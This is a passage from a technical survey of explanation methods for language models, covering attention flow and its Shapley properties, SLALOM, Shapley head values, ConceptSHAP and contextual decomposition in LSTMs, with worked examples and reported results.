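Abnar and Zuidema tested the scores on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the model should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". For 2,000 sentences, they compared each score's ranking of the words with the ranking from leave-one-out, in which they replaced one word at a time with a marker for unknown words. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The correlations with input gradients were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61, respectively. But in a DistilBERT sentiment model,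 none of the three scores had a correlation with gradients above 0.14.

Leave-one-out and gradients have weaknesses too, so agreement with them is limited evidence of faithfulness. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) notes that Abnar and Zuidema used no benchmark that assigns relevance independently of the network. It also omits attention flow from its experiments because the method is too slow. The time for rollout grows with the square of the number of tokens and the time for flow with the fourth power, so doubling the length of a sentence can make flow take 16 times as long.

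### The three propositions

The first proposition is that attention weights cannot be Shapley values if some player receives more attention than another. The proof is by contradiction. Shapley values must add up to the payoff for the full set, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky define the payoff as the sum of all attention weights and each player's score as the total attention it receives. A player that attends to others distributes weights that sum to 1, so it adds 1 to the payoff of any set it joins. Its Shapley value is therefore 1, however much attention it receives, which contradicts the assumption that some players receive more than others. Input embeddings do not attend to anything. When one is missing, its share of attention goes to the others and the total stays the same, so every input embedding has a Shapley value of 0, even though at least one receives attention. They extend the argument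 to rollout.

The proposition as worded rules out every possible game, but the proof excludes only the game in which the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1 whenever a player is missing. The requirement that scores add up to the total fixes the payoff only for the full set. Suppose two words receive attention of 0.7 and 0.3, and the payoff of any set is the sum of its members' attention. Each word then always adds its own attention weight, which is therefore its Shapley value.

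The proposition on leave-one-out has a similar gap. In a game with n features, each feature comes last in 1/n of the orders, and in those orders its contribution is its leave-one-out score. The Shapley value is therefore

φᵢ = (1/n) × leave-one-out score of i + the part from all other orders

The Shapley value and the leave-one-out score can be equal even when the second part is not zero, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that they must then differ. The two scores are equal if the second part is (n − 1)/n times the leave-one-out score, as it always is in an additive game. If a model adds 1.5 for "never" and 0.5 for "fails" whatever else is present, the leave-one-out score of "never" is 1.5. Its Shapley value is also 1.5, with 0.75 from the order in which it comes last and 0.75 from the other order. The scores usually differ when features interact, as with the redundant words "dull"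 and "boring".

For attention flow, the players are the nodes of one layer, such as the input words. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky run the maximum-flow algorithm once, on the whole graph, and record how much flow leaves each word. The payoff v(S) is the total flow that remains when all words outside S are blocked. Words in the same layer have no edges between them, so blocking one word removes its own flow and leaves the others' unchanged. Each word therefore adds the same amount, its own flow, to every set it joins, and this amount is its Shapley value. The proof does not work for players from different layers, because the same flow passes through successive layers and adding scores across them would count it more than once.

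### A game without interactions

The third proof works only because Ethayarajh and Jurafsky do not recompute the flow for each set of words. Suppose the algorithm assigns 0.4 to "never" and 0.1 to "fails". The payoffs are then 0 for no words, 0.4 and 0.1 for the single words, and 0.5 for both, so the interaction is 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0 = 0. The game is additive by construction, and the same method would turn raw attention weights, rollout scores or random numbers into Shapley values. So being a Shapley value in this sense is no reason to prefer attention flow to the scores that the other two propositions rule out.

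The result also gives no information about interactions in the model's prediction, because every interaction in the flow game is 0, even if the model has learned that "never" reverses "fails". In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's payoff, a group cannot contribute more than the sum of its parts. They attribute this restriction to SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's Shapley-based approach, but it does not apply to SHAP values in general.

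The Shapley guarantees also do not extend from the flow to the prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that if a token has zero flow in one layer but some flow in the layer below, the model must already have extracted all the token's information about the label. They base this on the null-player condition, but a null player in this game is a token that adds nothing to the total flow, and such a token may still affect the model's output.

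Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use total flow as the payoff, which they say reflects the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct. But total flow doesn't reflect confidence either when the prediction comes from a single position, as in BERT classifiers. The weights on the edges into that position sum to 1, so the total flow cannot exceed 1. The rollout scores correspond to a flow of 1, so the maximum is 1 for every sentence, however confident the model is.

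Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, object that words in the same layer can compete for capacity in later layers even if no edge connects them. Their counterexample has the same structure as the "never" and "fails" example above. Recomputing the maximum flow for each set of words gives "never" a contribution of 0.5 when it comes first and 0 when "fails" is already present. The interaction is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.5, and each word has a Shapley value of 0.25. These values equal the rollout scores here but can differ from them in other graphs. This version of the game does have interactions, but they are in the attention graph, not in the model's output. It also requires a maximum-flow calculation for every set of words, or for a large sample of sets.

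Metzger and colleagues also suspect that the original method violates symmetry. "Never" and "fails" have identical edges, but the algorithm may give one of them 0.5 and the other 0. The additive game still satisfies symmetry, because its payoffs already reflect this unequal division, which results from the algorithm's arbitrary choice of one of many maximum flows.

Their alternative computes the maximum flow separately for each word and defines the payoff of a set as the sum of its members' flows. They call the resulting correspondence with Shapley values trivial. This version treats "never" and "fails" alike, but the payoff for the whole sentence is 1.5, more than the graph can carry.

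Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) report in *Generalized Attention Flow* that attention graphs often have more than one maximum flow. To select one, they add a penalty that grows without limit as the flow on an edge approaches the edge's lower or upper bound. The penalised problem has exactly one solution, which approaches a maximum flow as the penalty shrinks. "Never" and "fails" would receive equal scores, because swapping them does not change the problem. Some versions of the method also calculate the edge capacities from gradients of the model's output, which ties the flow more closely to the prediction.

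An experiment by Metzger and colleagues shows how poorly attention flow can reflect a model's behaviour. A RoBERTa sentiment model rated "John is a good killer" as negative with a probability of 0.89. Adding a smiling emoji lowered this to 0.10 and made "positive" the most likely label, with a probability of 0.59. However, the emoji had a low flow score, and "killer" still had the highest. The emoji had a flow of 1 in some individual heads, but averaging over heads obscured this. Metzger and colleagues also point out that attention is only one factor in a prediction, because each layer also passes the averaged vectors through a feed-forward network, which the graph omits.

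### Why transformers fit additive explanations badly

In a transformer, the attention weights at each position sum to 1, so an additional token takes weight away from the others. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that transformers without information about word order cannot compute nontrivial additive functions of their tokens.

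Given the reviews "perfect", "perfect perfect", and so on, an additive model with a weight of 1.5 for "perfect" would raise its output by 1.5 for each copy. In such a transformer, each of k copies gets an attention weight of 1/k, and the average of k identical vectors is the same vector. The rest of the layer therefore receives the same input for any number of copies. Its output vectors are also identical, so the same argument applies to the next layer. The model's output thus stays constant, and the only additive functions it can compute are constants and functions of the first token alone.

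Real transformers also receive the position of each token, which could in principle let them count the copies. Leemann and colleagues argue that to do this, a network would have to undo the normalisation of the weights for every possible sequence, which is too much for a network of realistic size. To test this, they built a dataset of random sequences from a ten-word vocabulary, in which each word adds a fixed amount to the log odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two labels). They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on it and tested them on repetitions of "perfect". The models' outputs stayed almost constant as the number of repetitions grew, while a two-layer ReLU network learned the increase in log odds fairly well.

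If the models had learned the rule, the Shapley value of each copy of "perfect" would have been 1.5 at every sequence length. For BERT and GPT-2, the values were too high in short sequences and too low in long ones. Leemann and colleagues count this as a failure of the explanation, but the scores do not recover the rule behind the data because the models never learned it. If a model's output hardly depends on length, correct Shapley values have to divide a nearly constant total among more copies as the sequence grows.

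The proof also compares inputs of different lengths. If researchers replace missing words with a filler token that takes part in the attention, the length stays the same. A transformer that weights every token equally then computes an average over a fixed number of tokens, which is an additive function. The mismatch therefore matters most when researchers delete words rather than replace them.

As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, the softmax-linked additive log odds model, which gives each token two scores. The value uᵢ is the model's output when the token appears alone, and the importance sᵢ determines how much the token counts beside others:

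log odds = Σ αᵢuᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose "the" has a value of 1 and "dull" has a value of −2, but "dull" is much more important, so the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. The model's output for the pair is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.7. A researcher can recover the scores by running the model on each word alone, which gives the values 1 and −2, and then on the pair. The pair's output of −1.7 is a tenth of the way from −2 to 1, so the weight of "the" must be 0.1. For a vocabulary of V words, 2V − 1 runs are enough if the model follows the formula exactly. This procedure is numerically unstable in practice, so Leemann and colleagues fit the scores to a larger sample of outputs.

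They then removed up to ten tokens from real reviews and used each explanation to predict the change in the output. One version of SLALOM, fitted to copies of the same review with tokens deleted, had a mean squared error about 70 per cent lower than the next best method, an adaptation of layer-wise relevance propagation. This version of SLALOM took 3.8 seconds per review, compared with 11.6 for SHAP. Its advantage in accuracy was smaller when only the ranking of the words mattered. In a test that added the highest-ranked words first, SLALOM and SHAP had the same average result.

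Leemann and colleagues also found that the values agreed better than the importances with a simple word-counting classifier (rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.34). The importances were slightly better at predicting which words human annotators had marked as relevant in restaurant reviews.

SLALOM allows words to interact, but only through the weighted average. If "never" has a value of −1 and "fails" has a value of −2, every weighted average of the two lies between −2 and −1, so no choice of importances can produce the output of 2 for "never fails". Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover the meaning of phrases, so it cannot replace interaction measures for negation or idioms.

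### Shapley values of attention heads

Researchers can also use attention in a Shapley game whose payoff depends on the model's behavior. In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2025) treat the attention heads as players and the model's accuracy in judging grammar as the payoff. They rerun the model with different sets of heads switched off, so a head's contribution can depend on which others are active.

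Fekete and Bjerva took their sentences from BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which has 67 types of English sentence pairs from 13 areas of grammar. Each pair has a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". They shuffled the sentences within each type, so that paired sentences no longer differed only in the critical word, and trained BERT and RoBERTa to choose the grammatical one. They kept the original weights and trained only small added modules, to measure what the models had learned before this training.

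Both models have 144 heads, too many for an exact calculation, so Fekete and Bjerva sampled orders in which to remove them. They did not measure contributions once fewer than half of the heads remained, and they stopped sampling a head when they could tell with 90 per cent probability whether its contribution was positive or negative. This saves time, but it determines the sign of a score more reliably than its size.

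Each sentence type has a list of 144 scores. Fekete and Bjerva grouped types with similar lists into ten clusters, without giving the algorithm the area of grammar each type came from. Six clusters were largely the same in both models. One contained mainly sentences with words such as "ever", which usually need a negative or similar context. "Ever" works in "Only Bill would ever complain", for example, but not in "Even Bill would ever complain". Another cluster contained mainly sentences with reflexive pronouns such as "himself". In RoBERTa, agreement between determiners and nouns ("this sketch") shared a cluster with several types of subject-verb agreement, which also depend on number.

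The clusters were less clear in BERT, where one contained 25 of the 67 types, from nine areas of grammar. They were also unstable. Fekete and Bjerva repeated the clustering 100 times and scored how well the results matched the clusters in their analysis, from 0 to 1. RoBERTa's repeated clusters had a mean score of 0.77, but BERT's had a mean of 0.50, slightly less than the 0.53 that RoBERTa's clusters scored against the same BERT clusters. Random clusters scored 0.28, so there was some structure in BERT, but the membership of any one cluster is weak evidence.

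To test whether the heads mattered, Fekete and Bjerva switched off the ten highest-scoring heads for one sentence type and tested BERT on the other types. In three of the six clusters shared by both models, accuracy fell significantly more for types in the same cluster than for types outside it. These clusters covered words like "ever", reflexive pronouns, and questions and similar constructions in which a phrase appears away from its usual place. The difference was not significant for the other three clusters, but two of them contained only two sentence types each, too few for a reliable test.

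Types in the same cluster have similar head scores by definition, so they are likely to share many of their ten highest-scoring heads. The result confirms that the scores predict the effect of switching heads off, but it does not establish that the heads implement a grammatical rule. BLiMP generates its sentences from templates, and some heads may respond to words that recur within a cluster, such as "ever" or "himself". Fekete and Bjerva also warn that switching off a head by setting its output to zero creates a state that did not occur in training, which may reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to grammar.

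## Scoring concepts instead of words

Word scores explain one prediction at a time. To learn how a film-review classifier works in general, a researcher would have to read thousands of these explanations and look for patterns. In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) instead look for patterns inside the network, which they call concepts, and give each concept a single score for the whole dataset.

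### Finding concepts in a hidden layer

At each layer, a network represents a phrase as a list of numbers, which defines an arrow in a space with many dimensions. A concept is a direction in that space. If the arrows for harshly critical phrases all point roughly the same way, their shared direction is a concept. The similarity between a phrase and a concept is the dot product of their arrows, both scaled to length 1.

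A low similarity means only that the phrase is not close to the concept, so Yeh and colleagues replace similarities below a threshold with 0. They then rescale the phrase's remaining similarities so that their squares sum to 1. They used a threshold of 0.3 for text, so similarities of 0.6, 0.45 and 0.1 to three concepts become scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.

An earlier method, TCAV, needs people to collect examples of each concept they want to test, so it can only find what they thought to look for. Yeh and colleagues learn the directions automatically. They keep the network fixed and choose the concepts that maximise

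log probability of the correct label, given the concept scores
+ λ₁ × average similarity of each concept to its K nearest phrases
− λ₂ × average similarity between different concepts

The first term favours concepts that carry the information needed for the label. The λ₁ term keeps each concept close to real phrases, so that people can interpret the concept by reading those phrases, and the λ₂ term discourages duplicate concepts. The researcher chooses the number of concepts, K, and the two weights. For film reviews, Yeh and colleagues found and scored the concepts in less than 20 minutes on one graphics card.

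### Completeness

A set of concepts can look sensible and still omit much of what the network uses. Completeness measures how much of the network's accuracy survives when it has to predict from the concept scores alone:

η = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

To measure how accurate predictions from the concept scores are, Yeh and colleagues train a function g that turns the scores back into a hidden-layer vector. The remaining layers of the original network then make a prediction from this vector. The definition of completeness uses the best possible g, which they approximate with a small two-layer network. They keep the original layers because a new classifier trained on the concept scores might reach the same accuracy in a different way from the original network. Completeness puts the accuracy on a scale where 0 is the accuracy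 of guessing and 1 is the original network's full accuracy.

Both accuracies are measured against the correct labels, as Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. The rebuilt predictions can therefore be as accurate as the original ones but wrong about different reviews. Kůr and colleagues instead measure how well the concepts can reproduce the network's own outputs.

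### One score per concept

ConceptSHAP is the Shapley value of a concept, with the concepts as players and completeness as the payoff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sentiment network has an accuracy of 0.90 and guessing has an accuracy of 0.50. A "harsh words" concept alone gives 0.70, a "negation" concept alone gives 0.58, and both together give 0.86. The completeness values are then

η(harsh words) = (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.40 = 0.5
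η(negation) = (0.58 − 0.50) / 0.40 = 0.2
η(both) = (0.86 − 0.50) / 0.40 = 0.9

"Harsh words" adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 when it comes second, so its ConceptSHAP score is the average, 0.6. "Negation" adds 0.2 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its score is 0.3. The two scores sum to the completeness of 0.9.

The function g and the remaining layers can both be nonlinear, so completeness accounts for concepts that matter only in combination. Yeh and colleagues describe a network that outputs 1 when an odd number of its concepts are present. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the others, the full set has a completeness of 1. If any one concept is removed, the rest predict the output no better than chance, and completeness drops to 0.

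ConceptSHAP then divides these joint effects equally, as Shapley values always do. Three quite different pairs of concepts can therefore have the same scores (all accuracies are again invented):

| Relation between the concepts | Harsh words alone | Negation alone | Both | Interaction in completeness | ConceptSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They help each other | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.3 |
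| They contribute separately | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.6 and 0.3 |
| They overlap | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.86 | −0.4 | 0.6 and 0.3 |

An interaction index would distinguish the three cases, but it would still describe accuracy rather than the network's calculation. Suppose a network adds up three independent yes-or-no votes and predicts the majority, which is always the correct label. Knowing one vote gives an accuracy of 0.75. Knowing two also gives 0.75, because they settle the result when they agree and leave even odds when they disagree. Both accuracies correspond to a completeness of 0.5, so any two votes have an interaction of 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5, although the network only adds them.

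The method also leaves out whatever happens before the chosen layer. If the network has already combined "never" and "fails" into a vector that points towards praise, the phrase scores high on a positive concept. The explanation correctly treats the phrase as a unit, but it doesn't show how the two words produced that result.

### Shapes and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues tested whether their method recovers the right concepts by making images that each contained up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours and positions. Each image had 15 yes-or-no labels, which depended on only five of the shapes. Five of the labels were defined using "exclusive or", as in "shape 2 or shape 3, but not both".

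Each method produced five concepts. Twenty graduate students, eight per method, looked at the ten image patches closest to each concept and named the shape the patches had in common. Every student who judged Yeh and colleagues' method identified all five relevant shapes. Students identified an average of 3.9 shapes with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and 3.75 with k-means clustering. Two versions of ACE, an earlier concept-discovery method, averaged 3.0 and 2.75.

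This test favoured the method, because the researchers knew how many concepts to ask for and the shapes occurred independently of one another, unlike words and topics in real text. It checked which concepts the method found, but not whether their ConceptSHAP scores were right.

For text, Yeh and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on 37,500 IMDB film reviews and tested it on another 12,500. The network had an accuracy of 0.9. They defined a phrase as ten consecutive words. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97.

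To check that the concepts influenced the network, the researchers took five phrases close to one concept and added them to the end of every test review. Before this, the average output was 0.516, where higher values are more positive.

| Concept | Frequent words in its 500 nearest phrases | Example of a phrase | ConceptSHAP | Average output with phrases added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, ever, awful, waste | "wasting my time with a comment but this movie" | 0.280 | 0.103 |
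| 2 | not, too, even, never | "i feel like i was ripped off and hollywood" | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | like, see, love, good | "because marie has a crush on her attractive" | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful, hilarious | "peter falk is excellent" | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The ConceptSHAP scores should sum to the completeness of 0.97, but they sum to 0.901, and Yeh and colleagues do not explain the difference. Concept 2 has the highest score, but adding phrases from concept 1 changed the output almost three times as much. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 detects mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses, which would improve accuracy without changing the average output much.

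All four outputs changed as expected, but this is weak evidence for the concepts. Adding "awful" and "waste of time" to a review should lower the output of any competent sentiment classifier. A stronger test would have compared these phrases with equally negative ones that were far from the concept's direction.

### Sentiment, topic or grammar

None of the four concepts corresponds to a linguistic category. Concepts 1 and 4 are strong criticism and strong praise, and concept 3 seems to cover discussion of the plot. Concept 2 comes closest to grammar because its most frequent word is "not". However, "not", "never" and "doesn't" occur only 83 times in its 500 nearest phrases, and its frequent words also include "1" and "2", which Yeh and colleagues interpret as low ratings, so "negative opinion" describes the concept better than "negation". The lists exclude stop words, the common function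 words that would be most useful for recognising a grammatical pattern.

The method would probably miss many linguistic categories even if the network represented them. It scores concepts by how much they help predict the label, and predicting sentiment doesn't require separating nouns from verbs. Rare structures are even more likely to be missed. If a concept for an idiom corrected the prediction for one review in 100, it would raise completeness by only 0.01/0.40 = 0.025.

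Other models also show signs of word classes. In *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from four layers of a BERT news classifier. Most concepts in the later layers matched a single news topic, but some in the earlier layers consisted only of nouns or only of adjectives. They identified these by inspecting the words, without checking them against a part-of-speech tagger, so the result is only suggestive.

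### Tests on language models

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether ConceptSHAP's concepts affect the predictions of transformers. They used film reviews and news articles with a small transformer, with BERT, and with T5, which writes its answer as text. They extracted ten concepts from the next-to-last layer of each model and rebuilt the predictions from those concepts. They then set the concepts' scores to 0 one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed.

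For BERT on film reviews, the rebuilt prediction matched the original in 95.8 per cent of cases. Removing a concept changed this figure by only 0.06 percentage points on average. For T5 on news articles, none of the rebuilt predictions matched. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method often finds concepts that correlate with the prediction but have little influence on it.

Redundancy could also explain the result for BERT. Ten concepts are a lot for a choice between "positive" and "negative", and several may carry the same information, as "dull" and "boring" do in the leave-one-out example.

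Zhao and colleagues' own method, HI-Concept, adds a reward for concepts whose removal changes the prediction. For BERT on film reviews, this raised the average change from 0.06 to 9.47 percentage points, while 94.5 per cent of predictions from the rebuilt hidden vectors still matched the original predictions. But the researchers trained HI-Concept to increase nearly the same quantity they used to judge it. They also removed concepts from the rebuilt vectors, so the test does not establish that the original network depends on those concepts.

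They also asked four people to pick the words that best explained the predictions for 100 news articles. HI-Concept gave these words an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. This is evidence that its explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, measured readability and faithfulness separately, though not for ConceptSHAP. For their concepts, they sampled 100 single neurons and 100 sparse autoencoder directions from Pythia-70M, a small autoregressive language model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each hidden vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set.

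To measure faithfulness, Li and colleagues removed or slightly strengthened a concept in the hidden vector and recorded the change in the model's output. To measure readability, they calculated the similarity in meaning among the words that most activated the concept, and among the words that the concept made more likely as output. The best of these automatic measures had rank correlations with human ratings of 0.70 for the input words and 0.80 for the output words.

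Faithfulness and readability correlated only weakly (0 to 0.3), so a concept that people can easily name is not much more likely to influence the model than one they cannot. The faithfulness measures also agreed only moderately with one another, with an average correlation of about 0.5, so a concept's apparent influence depends partly on the measure.

One of the most readable concepts responded to "north", "west", "South" and other directions. It raised the probability of word pieces such as "ward", "bound" and "ampton", which can complete words like "northward" and "Southampton". This regularity of English vocabulary is more specific than the sentiment concepts in film reviews, but it is not a grammatical category.

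Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, compared ConceptSHAP, HI-Concept and three other methods on seven language models and four datasets. They report a trade-off between influence and interpretability. Their own sparse autoencoder found more coherent concepts, but those concepts had the second-largest effect on predictions. Their measure of a concept's effect, unlike ConceptSHAP's, uses only the sentences in which the concept is active, because averaging over the whole dataset undervalues rare concepts.

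Another way to test an explanation is to check whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) give this task to a language model, which sees examples and concept explanations and then predicts a classifier's outputs on new texts. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language model can bypass the explanations. For instance, a capable model can often classify a film review by itself, so a correct prediction doesn't necessarily mean the concepts were useful.

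### When concept scores add up

The framework of Kůr and colleagues specifies when scores for individual concepts account for a prediction. It treats concept discovery as an encoder, which turns a hidden vector into concept scores, and a decoder, which turns them back. The error of an additive explanation then has two possible sources:

error of the explanation ≤ error of the rebuilt prediction + additivity error

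The error of the rebuilt prediction is its difference from the original prediction. If any change in the hidden vector changes the output of the remaining layers by at most L times as much, this error is at most L times the error in rebuilding the vector. The additivity error is the difference between the rebuilt prediction and the sum of the baseline output and the concept scores.

If the decoder and the remaining layers together compute a weighted sum of the concepts with fixed weights, the additivity error is 0, and leave-one-out, gradient times input and adding a concept to the baseline all give the same score. For the earlier product x₁·x₂, leave-one-out and gradient times input give each feature a score of 1, while adding each feature alone to the baseline gives 0. The scores sum to 2 or 0, but the output is 1, so every method is off by 1.

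For smooth functions, Kůr and colleagues prove an upper bound on the additivity error that depends on the curvature of the function and the size of the concept scores. In the product example, this bound is 2. Yeh and colleagues' decoder is a nonlinear network, so the guarantee of exact addition does not cover it. ConceptSHAP scores sum to the completeness for the whole dataset, not to the output for any one review.

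Kůr and colleagues tested their bounds on an image classifier. With linear decoders, the concept scores summed almost exactly to the rebuilt prediction. With a nonlinear decoder, the bound was hundreds of times larger than the actual error, too loose to be useful in practice. The proof also assumes a smooth function, but this decoder contained ReLU units, whose slope changes abruptly.

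## Word interactions in recurrent language models

The idea that interactions between words follow the grammar of a sentence took shape before transformers became standard, in research on long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time. After each word it updates a cell state c, which serves as its memory, and a hidden state h, from which it makes predictions:

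cₜ = f × cₜ₋₁ + i × g

hₜ = o × tanh(cₜ)

Here g is the new content that could enter the memory at this step. The other three quantities are gates with values between 0 and 1. The forget gate f determines how much of the old memory the network keeps, the input gate i how much of the new content it adds, and the output gate o how much of the memory reaches the hidden state. The network calculates g and the gates from the current word and the previous hidden state, so an earlier word can weaken a later word's effect by partly closing a gate.

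### Splitting the hidden state

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) presents contextual decomposition, a method that uses these products to separate a phrase's own contribution from everything else. The researcher chooses a phrase, and the algorithm splits each state into two parts, h = β + γ. β comes from the phrase alone, and γ includes anything that involves other words. The algorithm starts both at 0 and updates them word by word. The network multiplies its last hidden state by a set of weights to produce an output, and multiplying β from that state by the same weights gives the phrase's score.

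To update β and γ, the algorithm first divides the forget gate, the input gate and the new content g among their inputs. Each of these adds a term for the current word, a term for the previous hidden state and a constant called a bias, then applies a nonlinear function that limits the sum's range. The algorithm gives each term its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over the orders in which the terms can be added. Suppose tanh receives two inputs of 1. The first one added raises the result from 0 to 0.76 and the second raises it to 0.96, so each gets the average of 0.76 and 0.20, which is 0.48. Murdoch and colleagues leave the output gate whole because dividing it did not improve their results.

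The algorithm then multiplies out the gate products. Suppose, with invented numbers for a single unit, that an LSTM has read "never" and is now reading "fails". The input gate is 0.4 and the new content is −0.6, so the unit adds −0.24 to its memory. Dividing both factors among the two words and the biases gives nine smaller products:

| | "Fails" in g: −0.6 | "Never" in g: −0.1 | Bias in g: 0.1 |
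|---|---|---|---|
| "Fails" in i: 0.2 | −0.12 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| "Never" in i: −0.3 | 0.18 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Bias in i: 0.5 | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

The β part contains the products that involve only the phrase, or the phrase and a bias. The γ part contains the rest, including the product of the two biases. For the phrase "fails", β is −0.12 + 0.02 − 0.30 = −0.40 and γ is 0.16. For "never", β is −0.05. For "never fails", β is the sum of everything except the product of the biases, or −0.29. The interaction is therefore −0.29 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.16, the sum of the two products that mix the words. It comes mostly from the 0.18 product, because "never" partly closes the gate to the negative content of "fails".

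Murdoch and colleagues calculated such interactions for an LSTM trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains film reviews with a sentiment label for every phrase in each sentence's parse tree. They looked at phrases of fewer than ten words that began with a negation. The interactions in phrases like "isn't a bad film" were clearly separate from those in phrases like "isn't very interesting", whereas leave-one-out interactions overlapped around zero. The vectors for these interactions also resembled one another, and the closest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails".

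Contextual decomposition was also good at finding a long positive phrase in a negative review, or the reverse. It reached 0.74 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well a method's scores separated positive from negative phrases, compared with 0.61 for gradients and 0.33 for integrated gradients.

These interactions come almost entirely from the gate products. In the tanh example, the two inputs score 0.48 each and 0.96 together, so their interaction is 0. Removing the inputs one at a time would give an interaction of 0.96 − 0.76 − 0.76 = −0.56. The averaging has already divided this effect between the two inputs, so subtracting their scores from the joint score cannot recover it.

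### Singular verbs and male pronouns

A sentiment classifier has to learn negation, even if it learns no other grammar, because negation changes the label. Subject-verb agreement in a language model is a more specific test, because grammar determines which word matters. In "the boys near the car greet", the verb has to agree with "boys", although "car" is closer.

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, applied contextual decomposition to a two-layer LSTM trained on Wikipedia. They changed the rule for assigning products so that β, the part of the model's state attributed to a chosen phrase, keeps the phrase's content even when a word outside the phrase controls the gate. The original rule would discard this interaction, which matters because the words between the subject and the verb help determine when the verb should appear, although the subject alone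 determines its form.

They then let the model choose between the singular and plural verb using only part of the hidden state. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

| Subject | Noun in between | Full model | Subject's part only | Biases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 |
| Singular | Plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 |
| Plural | Singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
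| Plural | Plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 |

With a plural subject, accuracy rose to 100 per cent when the model used only the subject's contribution, so the subject alone was enough to produce the plural verb. The model's biases alone nearly always produced a singular verb. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the singular is the model's default and that it predicts a plural only when a word provides evidence for one. Frequency doesn't explain the default, because the plural verbs in these tests occurred more than five times as often in the training text as the singular ones.

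The evidence that singular verbs do not depend on the subject is weaker. A singular subject does favour a singular verb, though less decisively than a plural subject favours a plural one. In simple sentences with no noun between the subject and the verb, the contribution of a singular subject gave the right verb in 73.3 per cent of cases. This rose to 91.3 per cent when the output layer's bias, which favours plural verbs, was removed.

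The sizes of these effects also depend on how the algorithm divides the gates. Murdoch and colleagues always added the bias first because this improved their results. That order gives the bias a larger share, so Jumelet and colleagues used every order. When they excluded all interactions with the gate biases, the subject of a simple singular sentence produced the right verb in 69.7 per cent of cases under their rule and 7.7 per cent under Murdoch and colleagues' rule. The singular default appeared under both rules.

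The gender tests used sentences such as "The monk liked the nun, because she was always nice to him". The model gave "he" a higher probability than "she" in only 1.2 per cent of sentences when both people were female, but in 84.6 per cent when both had stereotypically female jobs, such as nurse or housekeeper. The biases alone always favoured "he", which was nearly four times as frequent as "she" in the training text.

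A default of this kind is a problem for any comparison between attributions and grammar. A model can predict the right singular verb even when the verb's subject has a low attribution score, because the prediction depends partly on the network's weights and not on any word.

### Interdependence and the dependency tree

Agreement is one rule about one pair of words. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, asked whether interactions follow the dependency tree in general. For two words or groups of words A and B, they define decompositional interdependence as

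DI(A, B) = ‖h_AB − (h_A + h_B)‖ / ‖h_AB‖

Here h_A is the β part of the hidden state when A is the chosen phrase, h_AB is the β part when A and B are chosen together, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The hidden state is the one at the later of the two words. If the gate example were a complete hidden state, the interdependence of "never" and "fails" would be 0.16/0.29 = 0.55. Interdependence is 0 if the two contributions add up. Like the length of a Shapley residual, it does not show whether an interaction is reinforcement or redundancy.

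The researchers trained a one-layer LSTM with 400 units on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured interdependence in English sentences with hand-checked dependency trees.

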